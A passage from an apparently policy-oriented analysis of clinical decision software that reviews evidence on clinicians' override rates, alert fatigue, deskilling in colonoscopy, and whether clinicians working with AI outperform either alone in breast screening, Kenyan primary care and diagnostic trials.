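The last row of the table also shows a problem with the chart-review studies. A panel reviewing the second hospital's overrides would approve 90% of them, even though the clinicians there ignored 90% of the valid warnings. If clinicians dismiss alerts without reading them, the share of appropriate overrides equals the share of false alarms. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 reviewed alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed every one would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked alerts that doctors often overrode, so a typical set would have a larger share of relevant alerts. An appropriateness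 figure of 80% or 90% shows good judgment only if reviewers also check the alerts that clinicians obeyed and find that a much larger share of those were valid.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If a program gives 1,000 treatment recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and doctors reject 100, the rejected ones could include all of the errors or none of them. One proposal would cap the acceptable override rate at 40%, but van der Sijs noted that its proponents didn't explain the figure. A hospital could meet that cap by removing bad alerts or by making every alert hard to dismiss, including the bad ones.

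Better information can even raise the override rate. When van der Sijs added each interaction's level of seriousness to the alert text, doctors were better informed and overrode more alerts.

### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for habitual dismissal is alert fatigue, a decline in attention caused by the number and low relevance of alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes it as a shift from deliberate to habitual thinking. The review cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and busier wards may differ in other ways.

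In a British survey that van der Sijs reviewed, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. At a Boston teaching hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to about 75% in five years. Clinicians may have grown tired of the alerts, but a growing number of errors in the allergy records could also explain the rise.

Alert fatigue explains other findings less well. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the source of the outpatient kidney figures, found that prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%. Fatigue may not explain this difference, because the 40 prescribers in the first group triggered only about 50 kidney alerts each over three years, fewer than two a month. Perhaps they kept renewing the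 same drugs for the same patients and had already decided the risk was acceptable. The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts, so volume can't be the whole explanation.

It is also unclear how to recognize alert fatigue in the data. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would be a more convincing explanation if clinicians dismissed all types of alert at similar rates, but in the intensive care study override rates ranged from 2.3% to 97.1% across types. They suggest looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, measured from a baseline and adjusted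 for other causes. Nobody has validated that measure yet, but it would distinguish the two imaginary hospitals if the second had once been like the first.

### Newer alerts and language models

Unlike the older systems, which apply fixed rules, machine-learning systems flag prescriptions that are unusual for the patient's condition, and they interrupt less often. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested one called MedGuard on 438,596 prescriptions. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of them, or about 10,000, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Another system, MedAware, raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions in a hospital ward, and doctors accepted 43%.

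Both figures are high for drug alerts, but they don't measure the same kind of agreement. Doctors could accept a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, without changing the prescription. A doctor who did that may have been correcting an oversight, or may have entered whatever diagnosis would get the order through.

The most informative recent figures come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya that put a language model into its electronic records. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but may diagnose and prescribe. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to get advice from GPT-4o on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from 2024.

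The clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of the consultations, which resembles the familiar override rate. But the reviewers identified potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and the clinicians followed it fully or partly in 67 of those (58%). They acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. In the terms used for other software, their catch rate was about 42% and their wrong-rejection rate about 78%. Accepting and rejecting advice at random would have made the two rates equal, so these clinicians did worse than chance.

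That comparison is probably too harsh. On a second look, most of the serious cases involved the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who stuck to her own plan in those cases would count as following harmful advice, while following good advice usually meant changing the plan. The study also had no comparison group without AI. The reviewers found no patient harmed by the advice.

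Penda's second version gave advice automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its traffic-light display, in which green meant no action, yellow was advisory, and red required clinicians to review the advice before continuing, though they could still disregard it. In a randomized trial of this version, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% safe or mostly safe. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and did not follow 23.2%.

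The override rate was therefore either 23% or 80%, depending on whether a clinician who orders the suggested test but keeps the unsuitable drug is counted as overriding the alert. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. It rated all but 82 of the alerts as safe, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions came after sound advice. Clinicians in this trial erred mainly by making too little use of the software.

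### Why clinicians dismiss warnings and accept diagnoses

Under-reliance of this kind can coexist with the over-reliance in the experiments, sometimes in the same person. Part of the reason is that a doctor may choose whichever response finishes the task sooner. A drug warning arrives when she has made her decision and is trying to sign the order, so overriding it is quicker than going back. When a proposed diagnosis or a drafted treatment plan arrives, she is still working on the decision, and she can finish by accepting it.

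A doctor's experience with the software also shapes what she expects from it. If she has seen forty useless interaction alerts this week, she expects the next one to be useless, and if her diagnostic program has been right forty times, she expects it to be right again. Both expectations are reasonable and save time, but they are wrong in the rare cases that matter, when a warning is valid or a diagnosis is mistaken. Sánchez adds that fluent, assured language may make a generative model seem more reliable than it is, but found no study that had tested this directly.

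The Kenyan results suggest that clinicians' attachment to their own plans is a further reason. It would explain why they ignored good advice that contradicted their notes and kept errors that the model endorsed.

None of this is settled, because researchers have mostly studied warnings and diagnoses in different places, with different people and tasks. One result also conflicts with the idea that people accept whatever lets them finish the task. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. In the experiment with faulty drafts, by contrast, over a third of doctors sent them unedited. The drafts in the pilots tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't reliably save time, so clinicians may have finished faster by writing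 a short answer themselves.

### What this means for a rule that relies on review

A defender of the exemption could cite the override rates as evidence that doctors do not habitually defer to software. Doctors reject four out of five of its interaction warnings, and chart reviewers often agree with them. Doctors also follow some types of alert and dismiss others, which suggests that they know which ones deserve attention. On this reading, fears of automation bias come from artificial tests, and hospital logs show that doctors remain independent.

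The logs show that clinicians don't accept everything a computer tells them. But their independence only helps the patient if they reject the right things, and the override rate doesn't measure that. Most of the evidence also comes from software whose errors are the least dangerous to accept or reject. A doctor who dismisses a false alarm loses a few seconds, and dismissing a valid one usually leaves the patient no worse off than if the hospital had no such software, unless the doctor had been counting on it to catch her mistakes. Light oversight of simple drug alerts is therefore fairly easy to defend, even though so many of them are wasted.

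A program that proposes the treatment is different, because a wrong proposal can put a patient on a drug that the doctor would not have chosen. The exemption depends on her rejecting wrong proposals, and a long record of dismissing pop-up warnings is poor evidence that she will. If the program notes that the patient's kidney test is missing, as the FDA recommends, she may even dismiss that note out of habit.

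## Whether clinicians lose the skill that review depends on

Experiments and hospital logs show how clinicians respond to software at one point in their careers, but the exemption relies on their review for as long as they use the software. It treats their ability as fixed. A maker that satisfies Criterion 4 does not have to check whether doctors who have used its product for five years can still tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

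### How ability could change with use

A doctor who works out each diagnosis herself and later learns whether she was right keeps practicing the judgment she would need to question a program. If the program proposes the diagnosis, she gets less practice. *Ontological deskilling*, an article about expertise in precision medicine, reviews several accounts of this process, in which clinicians move from performing a task to supervising it, and trainees lose the repetition and correction that would have taught them to do it.

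Using AI may change how clinicians pay attention before it changes what they know. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved over the image less when the AI was on. Two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, inferred in a letter to a medical journal that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching. A doctor reading a chart might likewise stop looking for drug interactions if her software usually flags them.

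Trainees may never develop the skill. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "never-skilling" for what happens when junior doctors don't learn to reach a diagnosis because AI spares them the struggle of working one out.

Less practice isn't always harmful. In another letter to the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described "skill reallocation", in which a doctor who can rely on AI to spot polyps spends more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

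### The Polish colonoscopy study

Both letters responded to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centers had introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the same doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

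The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors remove the adenomas they find, and patients are less likely to develop or die of colorectal cancer after a colonoscopy if their doctor has a high detection rate. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggest that this is because a high rate reflects careful inspection of the whole bowel. They warn that AI could weaken the link between detection rate and cancer risk by adding tiny adenomas of uncertain importance to the count. The Polish comparison covers only examinations without AI, so a fall in the rate could mean doctors were inspecting less carefully.

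| Examinations without AI | Before AI (795) | After AI (648) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 0.0089 |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.071 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Cancers found | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) | 0.35 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. Adjusted for patient characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

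None of the other measures changed significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment, argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It is some evidence against one, but a less attentive doctor would probably miss small adenomas before large ones. Advanced adenomas were also so rare that the number found could have changed by almost half without the study detecting it.

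### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and AI wasn't the only change that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the four centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that fatigue or haste alone might have caused doctors to find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

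The patients differed too. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The statistical adjustment covered age and sex, but it could account less fully for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

After the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used it, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but AI is supposed to raise the rate. This makes it more plausible that doctors were busier or patients had fewer adenomas, since either would lower the rate both with and without AI. The same pattern would appear if doctors had become less attentive in all examinations and the AI only partly made up for it. Data from Polish centers that had no AI that winter would have helped to separate these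 explanations.

The fall was also uneven, and was largest at the two centers with the highest initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Among the doctors, the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

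Osmani also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues made a similar assumption when they argued that such experienced doctors were unlikely to have changed much in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. If experienced doctors do change that slowly, AI probably didn't erode their underlying skill in three months either. The data include 734 AI-assisted examinations, about 39 per doctor, though the doctors also used the AI in examinations that the study excluded.

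A change of habit is more plausible. A doctor who has become used to the AI's marks may search less actively when they are absent. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggested that relying on AI leaves clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They also thought the effect was unlikely to be limited to the AI system they studied, since it performs much like its competitors. But in their reply to the letters, they called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

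### Studies that found no loss

Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for a decline and didn't find one.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a measure that doesn't depend on laboratory results.

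The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The change was not significant after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. The odds ratio for the period after AI was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest decline is possible but one as large as Poland's is unlikely. Detection rates fell for three of the doctors and rose for the other three, as one would expect from chance.

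Pedersen and colleagues noted that they tested doctors after the AI was gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore last only as long as doctors keep using AI. That would reassure a doctor who stops using it, but a clinician who relies on exempt software has it every day. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

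The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at one center for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. In 4,712 examinations matched for patient characteristics, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that exposure alone causes a decline, though ordinary learning over three years could hide a small loss.

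Even after matching, the patients in rooms with and without AI may also have been quite different. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. Henry and East suggested that AI had distracted doctors from dangerous growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that the cancers averaged about two centimeters across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that unmeasured differences between patients were a more likely cause. If he is right, such differences could also have affected the seemingly reassuring detection rates.

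Together, the three studies make a rapid, general loss of skill in colonoscopy unlikely, but they don't rule out a slower loss, or a loss among doctors who rely heavily on AI.

### What trainees learn from AI

AI might also teach its users by pointing out things they missed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. After training, each doctor performed their first 1,000 examinations without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to inspect the bowel for about a minute longer, though inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations. Frequent alerts during training may have taught them to look closely.

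The difference of about five points is less certain than it looks from the 6,000 patients and the 95% confidence interval (2.9 to 7.6), because only six doctors took part and nobody assigned them to their training at random. One unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference.

The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they had it, and 36.3% afterwards. The increase from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates had done few of the later examinations. The trainees had also gained more than a year of experience by then, which could have concealed a loss of skill.

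Controlled studies in other specialties show some learning, mostly over short periods:

- Trainees who practiced robotic suturing with AI guidance did better than a control group even when both worked without guidance, as *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* reports.
- Twelve radiology residents studied breast ultrasound in one of three ways. Those who learned with AI scored 52 on average, close to the 54 of those taught by an expert and well above the 38 of those who studied alone, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*.
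- A short course that used variations in AI output to teach thyroid ultrasound improved residents' accuracy at once, but *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource* could not establish an advantage four weeks later.
- Students who practiced on 100 cases with AI got better at finding hip fractures, while students who practiced on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* attributes part of the difference to the number of cases and the lower accuracy of the chest X-ray program.

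Most of these programs were built or adapted for teaching. A program that helps a resident get through a busy shift may teach her much less. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code, which is close to what a reviewer has to do. However, the trial measured learning from a single task, not the loss of an established skill.

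The doctors with the least experience may rely on AI the most. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used polyp-detecting AI. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most of the late-career doctors had turned the system off. Thirteen interviews can't establish a general pattern, but if this one holds, studies of experienced doctors will underestimate the effect on less experienced ones.

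### Whether review needs the skill that declines

The Polish study measured how well doctors find polyps without help, whereas a reviewer judges advice she has been given. A doctor could get worse at finding polyps unaided and still be good at recognizing when the AI has marked a harmless fold of tissue. The researchers didn't count how often doctors rejected the AI's mistakes, so we can't use their results to calculate how often reviewers catch them.

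Searching does matter for errors of omission, because the clinician has to notice the problem herself, much as she would without the program. Recognizing a wrong recommendation also requires unaided ability, because she needs some idea of the right answer to compare it with. She may be able to forget exact doses without much danger, as long as she can still tell that a dose ten times too high is wrong.

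Studies of other kinds of automation differ on which abilities fade. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of pilots in which automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues cited other research in which pilots' manual skills declined. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That system did not use AI, so conventional software that follows fixed rules, as much exempt software does, could have a similar effect.

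Some lost skills stop mattering. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, says he once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because they can handle many of those complications with the newer methods. The same could happen with AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports gains from colonoscopy AI among American doctors of every skill level.

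This is a good argument for letting doctors depend on software shown to be reliable, but it doesn't support the exemption, which requires no proof of reliability.

The Polish study also doesn't show that exempt software needs FDA review. Software that analyzes colonoscopy images fails Criterion 1, so it is a device, and reviewing it before sale wouldn't keep doctors' skills from declining. If AI does weaken skills, it can do so whether or not the FDA has reviewed it. But patients depend more on those skills when the FDA hasn't reviewed the software. In the earlier hypothetical example, a program made 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and FDA review would have reduced them to 20. If doctors catch 60% of errors when the program is new, FDA review would spare 12 patients from wrong advice. If their catch rate falls to 40% after years of using the same program, it would spare 18.

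### What to measure in users of exempt software

Researchers could test whether clinicians lose this skill by giving them realistic cases, some with wrong recommendations, before they start using a program. They could then repeat the test with new cases after six months and again after several years. They would need to record how often clinicians catch wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, since a doctor who has only grown suspicious of the program would reject more of both. Some cases should contain a danger that the program's recommendation leaves out, and others should have no recommendation, to show whether a change comes from lost knowledge or misplaced trust.

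The study would also need a comparison group of clinicians who don't yet have the program, which the Polish study lacked. A hospital system could create one by introducing the program in randomly chosen clinics first. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 wrong recommendations in each group. That is about 40 doctors per group if each reviews ten wrong recommendations, or somewhat more because one doctor's answers tend to be similar.

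Clinicians' skill would be harder to monitor routinely in a clinic that uses software to rank treatments than in colonoscopy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of practice with the AI off. Endoscopy centers can run these audits because they already count adenomas, and a laboratory confirms each one. The clinic has no comparable measure, since several treatments may be reasonable and the patient may recover or deteriorate for reasons other than the treatment chosen.

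Measuring the effect on trainees would require a longer study comparing doctors who learned with such software and doctors who learned without it. American doctors already widely use chatbots, so residents who train without them may soon be hard to find.

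## Whether clinician and AI together make fewer errors than either alone

Even if doctors caught most of an AI's errors, and kept doing so after years of use, their review might not make patients safer. A doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to choose the right treatment, and her patient is no better off if she picks another unsuitable drug. She may also reject good advice and follow a worse idea of her own, in which case her review has caused an error.

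### What review corrects and what it adds

Four rates determine how many errors remain: the share of cases in which the AI is wrong (*e*), the catch rate (*c*), the wrong-rejection rate (*r*), and the chance that the doctor is wrong after she rejects the AI's advice (*q*).

Before review, *e* of all cases contain an error. The doctor rejects a share *c* of these and gets a share 1 − *q* of the rejected ones right, so she removes *e* × *c* × (1 − *q*). In the other 1 − *e* of cases the AI is right. She rejects a share *r* of these and gets a share *q* of the rejected ones wrong, which adds (1 − *e*) × *r* × *q*. Therefore

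error after review = *e* − *e* × *c* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *q*

Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 recommendations from each of two programs. In this invented example, she rejects 50% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones, and her own decision is wrong in 30% of the cases where she rejects the advice.

| | Program wrong in 10% of cases | Program wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
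| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 35 | 3.5 |
| Errors she introduces | 13.5 | 14.85 |
| Errors after review | 78.5 (7.85%) | 21.35 (about 2.1%) |

The clinician's review lowers the weaker program's error rate but more than doubles the better one's, though she is equally careful with both. The better program makes fewer mistakes for her to correct and gives more good advice that she might wrongly reject. At the rates at which she corrects mistakes and rejects good advice, her review reduces errors only if the program is wrong in more than about 4.1% of cases.

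In practice, the rates would change, because the doctor would probably question a more reliable program less often. If she caught only 20% of the better program's errors but rejected only 0.5% of its correct advice, the error rate would be about 1% with or without her review.

The value of *q* may also differ between the cases the AI gets wrong and the cases it gets right. An unusual disease that misleads the program may mislead the doctor too. If she is wrong in 60% of the cases where she rejects wrong advice, instead of 30%, her review lowers the weaker program's error rate only from 10% to 9.35%. But a program also makes some errors that no doctor would, such as recommending a dose ten times too high, and she would probably catch those and know the right dose. Only trials can show which kind of error is more common.

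### Breast screening

The largest trial of doctors working with AI is from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported on 105,934 women randomly assigned to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

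In a mammography screening trial, radiologists with AI found 338 of 420 cancers at screening (80.5%), while those without it found 262 of 355 (73.8%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.031). Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

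The remaining cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without, were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. That difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have harmed the patient. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found harmless cancers.

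This is still strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it. It can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone, because no group had its mammograms read only by AI. Gommers said the study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every image.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested AI alone on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, and it was also more sensitive than the human readers' final decision. But it would have recalled 6.5% of women for more tests, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. That is about two more cancers and ten more recalls per 1,000 women. A radiologist who reviewed the AI's recalls could spare some women unnecessary tests, as long as she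 didn't also dismiss the cancers.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without AI. After discussing their findings, they detected 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. With AI, they found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. They also cleared 86% of the healthy women with AI, up from 67% without it, which meant 71 fewer false alarms. Whether the 71 fewer false alarms outweigh the 23 additional missed cancers depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy woman.

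The AI in that experiment was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it may have made the readers too cautious about flagging cancer when half the women had it. The Swedish trial is better evidence of what happens in practice, but it tested experienced radiologists using an established AI system. The system's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, while an exempt program doesn't have to undergo any comparable testing.

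### AI Consult in Kenya

In Penda Health's traffic-light system, AI Consult, the clinician makes the plan and the software checks it, which reverses the roles that the exemption assumes. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to detect a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

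The first study of the tool covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't, according to OpenAI, which makes the underlying model and partnered with Penda on the study.

In the later randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

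The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI, compared with 90 of 675 at another. The researchers estimate five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

In a review of 2,000 consultations, clinicians using the AI tool had 71% higher odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan. Yet the researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition. A better written plan may not change what the patient receives. There was also little room for improvement, because about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure. The expert review of the tool's red alerts also found that clinicians ignored much of its sound advice.

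The tool costs four cents per patient, so even a small benefit would be worthwhile. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that it harmed anyone, but warned that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

### Trials that also tested the AI alone

Neither the Swedish nor the Kenyan trial can show whether people improved on the software's own decisions. For that, researchers need to compare the doctor alone, the doctor with AI and the AI alone on the same cases.

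*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Access to GPT-4 barely raised scores, and the small difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. But the researchers had refined its prompt, while the doctors wrote their own, and its score came from only three runs through the six cases.

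*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, by the same group, found a larger benefit for decisions about tests and treatment. The 92 doctors scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. With GPT-4, they also spent almost two minutes longer on each case. The scoring gave credit for good answers but did not penalize bad ones. The researchers assessed potential harm separately and rated it severe in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without, so the higher scores did not come with fewer dangerous answers.

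The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues also allows a three-way comparison, because the researchers recorded whether the system was right each time.

| Trial | What it measured | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* | Average score for tests and treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
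| Chanda and colleagues | Correct multiple-choice answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In the dermatology data, physicians added more than twice as many errors to the system's answers as they removed. Together they made 128 errors in 736 decisions, fewer than the physicians alone (215) but more than the system alone (92).

The system's result when working alone may overstate its accuracy, because the questions came from public test sets that the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions drawn from newer case reports, a version built on Llama 4 was right only 62.2% of the time, although open-ended questions are usually harder than multiple choice. The physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the system's, which may have made them reluctant to change their own.

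These results fit a pattern that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found across many fields in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain quality on creative tasks. It also tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

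The meta-analysis holds the combination of people and AI to a demanding standard, though it is sometimes taken to mean that they shouldn't work together. The combination usually did better than people alone, the comparison that matters to a clinic that would never let the software decide. The experiments also predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Newer models

Doctors also do better with newer models, but still not as well as the models alone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; expanded 2026) uses a test built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In April 2026 the researchers asked 101 doctors to write plans for six cases each. The doctors had only ordinary references for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two.

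The doctors scored higher with access to AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. The chat records suggest this was because GPT-5.4 proposed many appropriate steps that the doctors left out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's suggestions in those chats would have scored alone. So the doctors knew things that the AI had missed, but they lost more by discarding its good advice.

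This scoring probably exaggerates the AI's advantage. It penalized plans for every appropriate step they left out, including follow-up and counseling, which a doctor might do without writing them down. The doctors and the AI got nearly identical instructions to be complete, but a tired doctor may still list far fewer steps than a model, which can produce a long list without effort.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement closer to the one the exemption assumes. In 60 simulated consultations, Google's g-AMIE system interviewed patient-actors and drafted a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor then edited the draft and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Independent physicians rated the final decisions more highly than those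 reached when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced doctors did the interviewing and drafting instead.

The AI was evidently a better assistant than the people in this experiment. However, the people had to follow an unfamiliar rule against giving patients advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. An experienced doctor reviewed the drafts in every group, so the comparison doesn't show how much her review contributed.

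### Choosing between two answers

A doctor advised by a more accurate AI can still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, a doctor is wrong in 30, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong in three cases and both be right in 63. They will disagree in the other 34, with the AI right in 27 and the doctor right in seven.

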